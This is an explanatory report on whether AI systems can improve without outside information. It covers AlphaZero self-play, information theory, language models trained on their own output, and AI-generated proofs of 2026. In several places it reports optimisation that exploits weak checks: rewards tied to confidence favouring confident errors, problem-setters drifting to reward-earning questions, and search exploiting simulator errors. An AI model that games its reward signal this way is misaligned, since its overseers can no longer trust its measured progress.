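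Self-play also solves a problem that limited Schmidhuber's OOPS, which needed a person to arrange its tasks in a helpful order. A beginner who always plays a champion loses every game, and so learns little from the results about which moves were better. AlphaGo Zero's opponent is always about as strong as it is, so the games get harder as it improves.

Each improvement also helps produce the next, since a better network makes the search stronger and a stronger search gives the network better moves to copy. This is recursive self-improvement in the weaker sense, but it changes only the network's weights. The search method, the network's architecture and the training rule stay as people designed them.

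### One algorithm for three games

In 2018 Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported the final results for AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. (Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess.) AlphaGo Zero had tested each new network against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won 55 per cent of the games. AlphaZero dropped this test and kept training one network.

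| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero (short training run) | won 61% of games |

Stockfish, a champion chess program, and Elmo, a champion shogi program, relied on human knowledge of their games. AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, but it still beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of the thinking time.

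The short training times are a little misleading because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, and nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to more than five years on one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chess run produced 44 million games.

AlphaZero cannot have learned chess by memorising positions. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of possible chess positions at about 10^47. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 3 billion, which is fewer than one in every 10^37 possible positions. To play well in positions it had not seen, it had to find patterns that carry over from one position to another.

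AlphaZero started with a little more than the rules. Silver and colleagues list a network laid out like the board, the typical number of legal moves (which sets how much the program experiments), and a maximum game length. By far the most important item is perfect knowledge of the rules, which the search uses to work out what position each move leads to and to score finished games.

### One game and 10^20 games

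The rules of chess already determine the best moves in every position. A short program could find them by working backwards from every possible ending, if it had far more time than anyone has.

Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and that a short program can carry out the training, but AlphaZero's trained network has tens of millions of weights. These take up hundreds of millions of bits of memory, which raises the question of where all that information came from.

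Self-play adds hardly any information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, because the training program, the seed for its pseudorandom choices and the number of games determine every weight in the network. Specifying 44 million games instead of one takes about 25 more bits.

In 2023 a commenter on the reply to @atroyn compared AlphaZero after one game of self-play with AlphaZero after 10^20 games. Their source code differs by only about four characters, but only the second would be a good opponent for someone who wants to play Go now. At the speed of the 2017 chess run, 10^20 games would take more than two billion years.

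The improvement is easy to measure if the time per move stays fixed. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero throughout its training at 0.4 seconds per move, on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The untrained network played at random. They also tested the final network without search, playing whichever move it rated highest, and it scored 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero scored 5,185.

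The runs may not have been perfectly closed. When thousands of chips work in parallel, small timing differences can change the order in which games reach the training process, which lets in some outside randomness. This made little difference to the outcome, since Silver and colleagues found that separate runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength.

### What the data-processing inequality forbids

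The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of Claude Shannon's information theory, seems at first to rule out such gains. Let W be some fact about the world, X the data a system has, and Y anything the system computes from X, with or without random steps. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In words, processing data cannot increase what it tells us about an outside variable. Levin proved a similar result for algorithmic information.

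For the coin in the street, W is the result of the toss and X is the archive. The archive contains nothing about the toss, so I(X; W) is zero, and so is I(Y; W) for any Y that the scientist in the room computes from the archive. If the archive also includes a message from a passer-by who saw the coin but misreports 11 per cent of tosses, the message supplies about half a bit of information about the toss. The scientist cannot increase that amount by copying or studying the message.

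The inequality also holds for chess, but it rules out nothing of interest. Suppose a position is picked at random from a collection in which perfect play leads equally often to a white win, a black win and a draw. The result carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information. The position determines the result, so it already contains all 1.58 bits, and no calculation can add more. AlphaZero's estimate contains at most 1.58 bits about the result, and fewer if it is sometimes wrong.

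By Shannon's measure, AlphaZero's estimate is an imperfect copy of information that was already on the board. A player with one minute to move would still much rather have the estimate than the board alone. The data processing inequality does not reflect this, because it assumes an observer who can instantly work out everything that follows from the data.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this ideal observer with a limited one. They describe the observer by a set V of prediction methods that it can use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average number of bits by which any method in V fails to predict Y, on the scale where a fifty-fifty guess loses one bit. H_V(Y | X) is the same for methods that can also see X. The usable information that X provides about Y is the difference:

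I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose X is the result of two fair coin tosses, Y records whether they match, and an observer can look at only one toss. Seeing one toss doesn't help predict whether the two match, so the usable information about Y is zero, though Shannon's measure gives one bit. If a computer then compares the tosses and replaces the first with the answer, the observer can look at that and predict Y perfectly. The usable information has risen from zero to one bit without any new data.

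Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. The encrypted and decrypted texts contain the same Shannon information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted text. If V, the set of methods available to the reader, includes every possible method, usable information becomes ordinary mutual information and decryption no longer increases it.

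Some say that increasing usable information through processing violates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that it doesn't, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is mostly about wording. The inequality holds for Shannon information, but usable information is a different quantity that does not obey it.

The concept of usable information also handles the coin in the street correctly. Xu and colleagues prove that if X is independent of Y, then X provides no usable information about Y, whatever methods the observer has. If the scientist's archive is independent of the toss, so is anything the scientist computes from the archive. A limited observer can therefore gain usable information by computing the consequences of known rules, but can't compute how an unseen coin landed.

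Xu and colleagues used the measure to work out which variables in a dataset depend directly on which, including which genes regulate one another, and to remove attributes such as sex from data, a task called "fair representation". It did better on both tasks than methods based on Shannon's mutual information, which is hard to estimate when there are many variables. These experiments support the measure as a practical tool, but they did not test self-improvement.

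The measure is less suited to describing how AlphaZero learns. Finzi and colleagues object that V limits the time needed to make a prediction but not the time needed to find a good prediction method. If V is the set of all networks of AlphaZero's size, it already includes the fully trained one, so the usable information in a chess position is the same before and after training.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues therefore put a single limit, T, on computing time. They also separate what an observer can learn from data into structure and randomness. Among all programs that run within T, they choose the one that minimises

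length of the program + average number of bits still needed to specify the data

The length of this program is the data's "epiplexity" (short for epistemic complexity), which measures the patterns that the observer can learn. The number of bits still needed is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program captures a few patterns in a dataset and leaves 900,000 bits to specify. A 60,000-bit program captures many more and leaves 700,000. The longer program gives the smaller total, 760,000 bits against 901,000, so the epiplexity is 60,000 bits. An observer without enough time to run the longer program would find an epiplexity of only 1,000 bits, and the data would look more random.

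A long record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity because it has no pattern to learn. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer with realistic computing power, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator also has almost no epiplexity, though its time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum. The output therefore looks new to such an observer but contains almost nothing it can learn.

#### A deterministic process that creates something to learn

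To find processes that do create learnable structure, Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, and a fixed rule determined each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language-model networks to predict the row 48 steps later, for three rules that take the same space to write down and the same computation to run:

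- **Rule 15** produces simple repeating patterns. The networks soon predicted them perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low.
- **Rule 30** produces apparent chaos. The networks made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity close to zero.
- **Rule 54** produces a mixture of order and disorder. The networks improved slowly and kept improving with more training, which means high epiplexity.

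So deterministic processes can create structure that takes effort to learn, but not all of them do. A closed system will learn nothing from running something like rule 30.

Another experiment with rule 54 shows why a limited learner may need more structure than the process that produced its data. One type of network directly predicted the row 64 steps ahead, while another wrote out intermediate rows first. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity rose with training, probably because the network was learning how moving patterns travel and collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, writing out the steps suddenly worked better, and epiplexity fell sharply because the simple rule was then enough.

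Finzi and colleagues explain AlphaZero in the same way. An observer with unlimited time needs only the short program that works backwards from every possible ending. A player with a minute per move needs a large store of patterns instead, which self-play produces. Bennett's logical depth is a similar idea, but it concerns how long an object took to make rather than what a learner with limited time can extract from it.

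Learners can also learn a skill that the program generating their data lacks. In one test, a program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities and gave the network only part of the table. The network learned to infer the missing part from the sequence so far, which the program never had to do.

The order of the data also affects what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained some networks on records of human chess games that listed the moves before the final position, and others on the same records with the final position first. Both versions contain the same Shannon information. Putting the final position first made the moves harder to predict but gave higher epiplexity. After some further training, the networks that had seen the position first were no better at chess puzzles but clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

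Epiplexity measures how much structure there is to learn, not whether any of it is useful. Estimates of it depend on how well researchers can train neural networks, and a better method might find a shorter program. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that data exist whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. But for a trillion bits, that logarithm is only about 40. The case for much larger amounts, such as the amount in AlphaZero's network, rests on experiments and analogy.

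### When the simulator differs from the world

AlphaZero had two advantages that most learners lack. Its simulator was perfect because the rules of chess fully define the game, and those rules also gave every finished game a clear result. A program that writes essays or designs policies has no such rule to score its output, although tests and proof checkers can score a language model's work in some subjects.

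The third advantage was that the goal never changed. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so their results do not show whether learning chess would have helped a network learn shogi faster. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that AI systems with great skill at one task often fail when that task changes even slightly.

An error in the simulator can make self-play counterproductive. A chess game is a draw by stalemate when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. If AlphaZero's simulator wrongly scored stalemate as a win for that player's opponent, AlphaZero would learn to force stalemate as readily as checkmate. In real games, it would then turn many winning positions into draws. Further training would not correct this, because the simulator would keep scoring stalemate as a win.

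Searching harder can also make a system rely more on its simulator's mistakes. A walking robot might have 1,000 possible gaits, all of which would really carry it 10 metres a minute. Its simulator misjudges each gait's speed by a random error, typically about 1 metre a minute. The gait that looks best will seem to cover about 13.2 metres a minute on average, purely because its error is unusually large. With a million gaits, the best will seem to cover about 14.9 metres a minute, but the robot will still cover only 10.

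A single real trial would probably reveal the mistake, but a closed system cannot run one. Its simulator comes from the data and assumptions it started with, so by the data-processing inequality, a billion simulated walks contain no more information about real floors than those did. The system can train in many simulators that all fit its data, then favor gaits that do well in every one. That protects it from errors peculiar to one simulator, but it cannot detect an error they all share, such as underestimating how slippery ice is, until the robot walks on real ice.

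## Language models trained on their own output, 2022 to 2026

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Training it on a large part of the internet, a stage called pre-training, produces a base model that can answer questions, write programs and work through mathematical problems. The experiments below test how much a base model can improve by training on its own output. AlphaZero could score every game it played because the rules of chess determine who has won. A language model usually has no such rule for scoring its answers, so how much it improves depends on what checks them.

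### The basic loop

In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced an influential early method, STaR. As Liu and van der Schaar describe it, the model starts with a few worked examples and a larger set of problems that come with answers but no reasoning. It then repeats three steps:

1. Write out reasoning and an answer for each problem.
2. Keep the attempts whose answers match the answer key.
3. Train on those attempts, which makes similar reasoning more likely next time.

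When the model fails a problem, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads there.

The filter checks only final answers, so it also keeps lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 multiple-choice questions and guesses the other 60, with four options each. It will guess about 15 correctly, so about 15 of the 55 solutions it trains on, or 27 per cent, will contain worthless reasoning.

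Later systems took over more of the training process. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, distinguish models that learn from their own answers, as in STaR, from models that also set their own problems and models that also score their own work. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to mid-2026 on these and related methods, 74 per cent of them from 2026. Nearly all the papers study improvement against a fixed standard. Few publicly known systems also rewrite the standard, though the leading AI companies publish little about how they train their models.

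### What people still supply

Self-training can look more independent than it is. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69 per cent measured their progress against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. People usually wrote these targets.

An answer key's contribution depends on the subject. In arithmetic, the answers follow from the questions, so the key saves work that a closed system could in principle do itself. In a quiz about people and places, the key contains facts that the system might never be able to compute. A test suite records what somebody wanted a program to do, and a stronger judge's scores reflect what the judge learned in its own training.

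The amount of information can be small. If a model gets half of 10,000 problems right, marking its answers supplies at most 10,000 bits, which is few compared with the network's billions of adjustable weights. But those bits determine which attempts the model learns from. A list of problems without answers also helps, because somebody chose problems that were relevant and not too hard, as Schmidhuber did for OOPS. Even a researcher who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score passes on up to 3.3 bits (log₂ 10).

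A system that has the answer key from the start still counts as closed here. But its progress shows what it can do with answers that people worked out, so it is weaker evidence of what the system could have found alone.

### Sharpening

By the data-processing inequality, a model cannot gain information about the outside world by processing its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain why it might improve anyway: a model may rate good answers highly and yet seldom produce them. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the answers with the highest "self-reward", a score that comes from the model alone:

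sharpened answer to question x ≈ the answer y with the highest r_self(y | x)

In the simplest version, r_self is the logarithm of the probability that the base model gives to the whole answer.

A language model writes one word at a time, so it may not produce its most probable answer. Suppose it begins a solution with "Since" 60 per cent of the time and with "Let" 40 per cent. "Since" leads equally often to three different solutions, so each has a probability of 20 per cent. "Let" nearly always leads to one solution, which has a probability of 38 per cent. A program that picks the most likely word at every step starts with "Since" and misses the most likely solution. There are far too many possible answers of realistic length to compare them all. Calculating the probability of one given answer is easy, but finding the most probable answer is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any problem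 whose solutions are easy to check.

Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks. They drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. That answer was often more accurate than one produced by picking the most likely word at each step. They then trained some of the models on answers chosen this way, and those models did better without having to draw 50 answers each time.

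The method needs what Huang and colleagues call coverage, which means that the base model must already give good answers a reasonable probability. A good answer with a probability of one in a thousand will appear about once in a thousand attempts, but one with a probability of one in a trillion will in practice never appear. Huang and colleagues prove that a form of reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely) can get around this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

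Sharpening makes a model more likely to give the answers it already rates most probable, which helps only if those answers tend to be right. One version of the reinforcement learning method squares the probability of every answer and rescales the results to add up to one, so probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent become 78, 20 and 2 per cent. If the most probable answer is wrong, the model becomes more confident in its mistake. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Tan and colleagues that found this pattern in practice, with rewards tied to confidence giving too much credit to confident mistakes.

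### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model can gain by checking its own work. When the model simply accepts or rejects each answer, their measure is

gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all the answers

Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are right, and its check accepts 32 of these along with 18 of the 60 wrong answers. Of the accepted answers, 64 per cent are right, a gap of 24 points over the original 40 per cent. If training reproduces the accepted answers, the next version of the model will score 64 per cent. If the check accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero and training on the accepted answers would not raise the score.

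If the check's mistakes are random, another round raises the accuracy to about 83 per cent. If the check always accepts the same 18 wrong answers, the model now produces only answers that the check accepts, so another round filters out nothing.

The experimental results were closer to the second case. Song and colleagues ran the loop on four models with 7 to 72 billion weights, using school mathematics problems. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four. For the two smaller models, part of the first round's gain came from learning to write answers in the required format. The models' answers also became less varied. The models were right more often on a single attempt, but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts.

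The gap also varied greatly between subjects. On 3,610 trivia questions it was below one point for models of every size, although the largest answered 41 per cent correctly. A model that never learned who wrote a song is no better at recognising the right name than at producing it. Most models also had no gap on small Sudoku puzzles, even though the solutions are easy to check. A 72-billion-weight model solved only 9 per cent of the puzzles, but about 26 per cent of the solutions it accepted were right. Smaller models gained nothing from checking, probably because they could not do it reliably. For some kinds of check, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computing used in pre-training.

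A model can also check its work by majority vote, treating its most common answer as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that voting produced a positive gap on three sets of test questions. Voting works well when the model's mistakes are spread across many different answers. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and six different wrong answers 10 per cent each, a vote over many attempts will almost always select the right answer. If it gives a single wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, the vote will usually select that wrong answer.

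### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed both the human-written problems and the answer key. One model sets programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter, which is software that runs programs, supplies the correct results. There are three kinds of task:

- Predict the output of a program from its input.
- Find an input that makes a program produce a certain output.
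- Write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

The interpreter runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the results differ. The model's reward for setting a task is one minus its success rate at solving it, but a task it never solves earns nothing. A task it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one it always solves earns zero. This pushes the model to set harder tasks as it improves, much as an opponent in self-play gets stronger as the player does.

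Zhao and colleagues supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and wrote that the model could have started without it. The average score of a 7-billion-weight coding model on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. This was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, although the comparable models had trained on thousands of human-made problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, though it had practised only on programs.

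Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. On tests that resembled the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the larger two kept improving.

These gains depend heavily on pre-training. An 8-billion-weight model from another family, Llama, gained only 3.2 points. Some of the improvement may also be the base model learning to answer questions properly. The general-purpose 7-billion-weight model in the comparison scored 39.8, and its developers' "instruct" version, trained to follow instructions, scored 46.7. So "zero data" means no further data after pre-training on a very large amount of human writing. But the interpreter is a fixed program, so a system that includes it from the start is closed, and this one improved.

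In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model without the interpreter. One copy of the model, the challenger, writes questions. Another copy, the solver, answers each question several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct for training. Huang and colleagues report that after three rounds, an 8-billion-weight model had gained 3.81 points on general reasoning and a 3-billion-weight model 3.65. But Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *SPICE* that R-Zero gets worse after three or four rounds, as the share of its training answers that are correct falls from 79 to 63 per cent.

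The design is partly responsible for this decline, because the challenger gets the highest reward when only half of the solver's answers agree. A vote is least reliable on those questions, whereas an interpreter is as reliable on hard programs as on easy ones.

A model's score can fall during training even while it is still learning. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, the solver's accuracy dropped sharply whenever a new batch of questions arrived, because the new questions were harder.

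Work in 2026 has mostly varied the same arrangement. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) avoids training a challenger but still takes its training answers from the solver. The solver stays fixed while it labels a batch, so the labels are consistent but no more accurate. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role, and *G-Zero* (2026) extends self-play to open-ended writing, where there is no single right answer to vote on. *Agent0* pairs an agent that sets tasks with one that uses tools to solve them. Such a system stays closed if its tools only compute, as an interpreter does, but a live web search would bring in outside information.

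### Adding a library

In SPICE, a language model plays two roles. As the challenger, it draws a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. As the solver, it has to answer without seeing the passage. Early in training, the challenger used a passage about the solar system to ask, "What is the diameter of the Moon?" Much later, it used the same passage to write a question about an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver had to work out the distance to the star from the sizes of the two bodies and the distance to the moon.

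Liu and colleagues also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero themselves under the same conditions. These are the average scores on mathematics and general reasoning:

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
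| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best every time, but the two systems without documents achieved about 40 to 80 per cent of its gain. R-Zero nearly matched Absolute Zero, so over a short run a majority vote can be almost as useful as an interpreter. The interpreter's advantage should grow in longer training, as R-Zero's labels get worse.

Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting self-improvement needs an external source of information, but their most direct test only partly supports this. Using the smaller Qwen3 model, SPICE scored 43.9 with the documents and 40.7 without them. It also scored 40.7 when they kept the documents but rewarded the challenger by Absolute Zero's formula instead of their own. Choosing questions of the right difficulty therefore helped about as much as having the documents.

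The library was also fixed before training began, so a closed system could have stored the same 20,000 documents, just as the scientist in the room has the archive. SPICE therefore shows that a system can gain from data it has not yet fully used, but provides little evidence about whether it needs new observations. A system will eventually learn less from a finite library, but these runs were too short to show when.

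### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), training with checkable rewards mostly brings out abilities that the base model already had. The base models sometimes produced the same reasoning as the trained models, and training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve at all. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. However, learning from a stronger model's answers did introduce new patterns of reasoning.

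Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of its attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Training raises A to 90 per cent and lowers B to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5 to 45 per cent. With 500 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only A. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern when models checked their own answers.

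The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) states the opposite view for training that presents problems in a helpful order. Order could matter because this kind of training needs successes to reward. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem only about once in a million attempts, but it will solve a five-step problem once in 32. If practice on short problems raises its success rate to 95 per cent per step, and the skill carries over, it will solve the 20-step problem more than a third of the time.

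Whether training on its own output gives a model a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed. A base model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts and a verifier it could eventually find any answer, much as Levin's search could. By that standard, no training adds an ability. But if only a hundred attempts are allowed, raising the chance of success per attempt from one in a million to one in three makes a previously unsolvable problem solvable.

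The narrowing is still a drawback, because a mathematician who can run thousands of attempts and check them all automatically may prefer a model that sometimes tries something strange.

### Model collapse and what came after

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in which each generation of a language model was trained on text from the one before. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, and later generations degenerated. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this "model collapse" as a gradual forgetting of how varied the original data were. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse if each generation's text was added to the original data instead of replacing it. A closed system can do this too, because keeping the original data requires no new information from outside.

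Zenil and colleagues have since worked out how the loss happens in a simple case, where a model draws N samples of its own output and their frequencies become the next model. Chance alone removes an average of 1/N of the diversity in each generation, with diversity measured as the probability that two random outputs differ. With 1,000 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 700 generations.

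They also calculated how much original data would correct an initial error if sampling noise were negligible. Suppose original data make up half of the first update, a third of the next, then a quarter, a fifth and so on. The error shrinks to zero, even though the share of original data does too. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error shrinks only to half its initial size. They concluded in an earlier version of their paper that the share must not shrink to zero, but withdrew this in the revised version. Chen and colleagues repeat the earlier conclusion. Nobody has established how little original or outside data a real language model needs.

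Keeping the original data does not prevent every failure. Chen and colleagues describe systems whose problem-setters end up producing a narrow range of questions that earn good rewards. They also cite work by Lin in which a model learned to write code with a real pass-or-fail check as its reward. Its accuracy rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes almost to zero. A sound verifier keeps a system from counting failures as successes, but the training method can still damage the model.

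*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". This fits most of the experiments, but it covers only particular methods over short runs. The larger Absolute Zero models were still improving when the smallest had levelled off.

### Zenil's argument, and checks that improve

A short calculation supports Zenil and colleagues' view that a self-training system needs an independent check. Suppose a model's outputs follow the distribution Q, and its successor R trains only to imitate them. The successor's average loss is

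H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the outputs, which the successor cannot change. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are identical, so perfect training produces an exact copy. If the successor is better, something other than imitation must have favoured the better answers.

This is correct. It is also consistent with every success above, because each system filters or rewards its answers. Zenil and colleagues call a loop closed only if it has no independent standard of correctness. Absolute Zero is open by that definition, because the interpreter can show that the model's answer is wrong, but it is closed by the definition used in this report.

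In the same paper, Zenil and colleagues test whether language models come close to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. They had 26 models predict sequences of digits generated by short programs, and compared them with a simple method based on counting. A predictor that gives this method a weight of one-tenth can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. Zenil and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that ordinary training leads to ideal prediction. But it also means that the models could improve without new data by making much better use of the data they already have.

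Chen and colleagues' strongest point is that a system meant to improve at everything will eventually need better checks as well as better answers, and the more of the checking it does itself, the less there is to reveal its mistakes. They rank proof checkers as the best available check, followed by tests that run code, judges that are themselves trained models, and finally a model's own confidence. They report that improvements have been more convincing when the checks were better, but they describe this as an impression from the literature and did not measure it.

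One experiment in their survey shows how weak the bottom of that ranking is. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds with no outside feedback, mostly rewording what they had already written. The amount that changed from one round to the next fell by 55 per cent, but it rose again after a single verification step in the third round.

Several groups in 2026 have therefore started training the checker along with the model. This could help where practice improves judging, as it seems to for Sudoku. It will not help with the trivia questions, because the checker lacks the same facts as the model. It could also make matters worse if the checker learns from verdicts that the model got wrong. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether such systems correct their own mistakes or just move them from the answers to the checker.

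## Mathematics and AI research as tests of closed computation, 2022 to 2026

Mathematics is the subject in which a lack of outside information limits a system least, because theorems follow from axioms and a proof checker can confirm a correct proof without an answer key or anything else from outside. Lean is the most widely used checker in this work. A person or a program writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules.

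### Three proofs from 2026

VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products, and they differ only in that some products in the determinant have a minus sign. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in the number of rows. His conjecture is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find.

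An internal Anthropic model proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, and OpenAI released its own proof the same day. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives both bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). In Anthropic's version, the permanent needs at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations

for some constant c. OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The polynomial n^10 equals exp(10 × log n), so if c is 1, the bound overtakes it once log n passes 1,000, for tables with about 10^434 rows. The theorem is about what happens as tables grow without end. The best known method takes about 2^n steps.

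新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) says Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean proof is 73,000 lines. Lean checks every step of the proof, but it cannot check that the theorem in the file matches the one in the paper, so someone has to compare the definitions. That is much less work than checking the proof, but a system that got a definition wrong could produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

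Both proofs end with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century trick that builds an object differing from every item on a list. Legg used it to defeat any given predictor. The difficult part of the proofs is the "compression" step before the diagonalisation. In more than forty years, nobody had proved a bound for the permanent much above n². In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Tom Gur of Cambridge considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

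In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, it states that waves can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment than at its strongest. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) describes the earlier human work. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In 2025 Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case of the Kakeya conjecture, which follows from local smoothing. The AI proof covers every dimension and relies on a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The models produced the proof on 18 October and a Lean version the next day.

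Work on the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to how prime numbers are distributed, shows that computation can add something useful even after a proof exists. Aaronson reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models in November to prove it in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). The shorter proof establishes nothing new about primes, but it takes up about 230 times less space and should be much easier to study.

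None of these proofs needed a new observation about the physical world, but they relied heavily on what people already knew. The models had trained on human mathematics, and people had stated the conjectures and singled them out as worth proving. The models still did more than rearrange published work. In October OpenAI also proved the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson in messages included in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". She also complained that the paper is almost impossible to read without AI help.

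In terms of the locked room, the models had the archive, and the archive implied much more than anyone had worked out. An exhaustive search like Hutter's would in principle reach any of these proofs, but only after writing out every shorter candidate, and 73,000 lines of Lean probably amount to millions of bits. Surprisingly, a trained network could narrow the search enough for a data centre to finish it.

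There may be a limit to how far this can go. 新智元 cites a 1956 letter to von Neumann in which Gödel observed that a machine able to find any proof of length n in about n or n² steps could completely take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. If P ≠ NP, no method can find proofs that quickly for every theorem. Aaronson puts the probability of P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. A method could still work for most of the theorems people care about, and the proofs of 2026 are some evidence that one does.

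### Faster algorithms

Proving the Riemann hypothesis would make a system better at proving things only by giving it something to learn from. A faster algorithm can help more directly, because the system may be able to run it.

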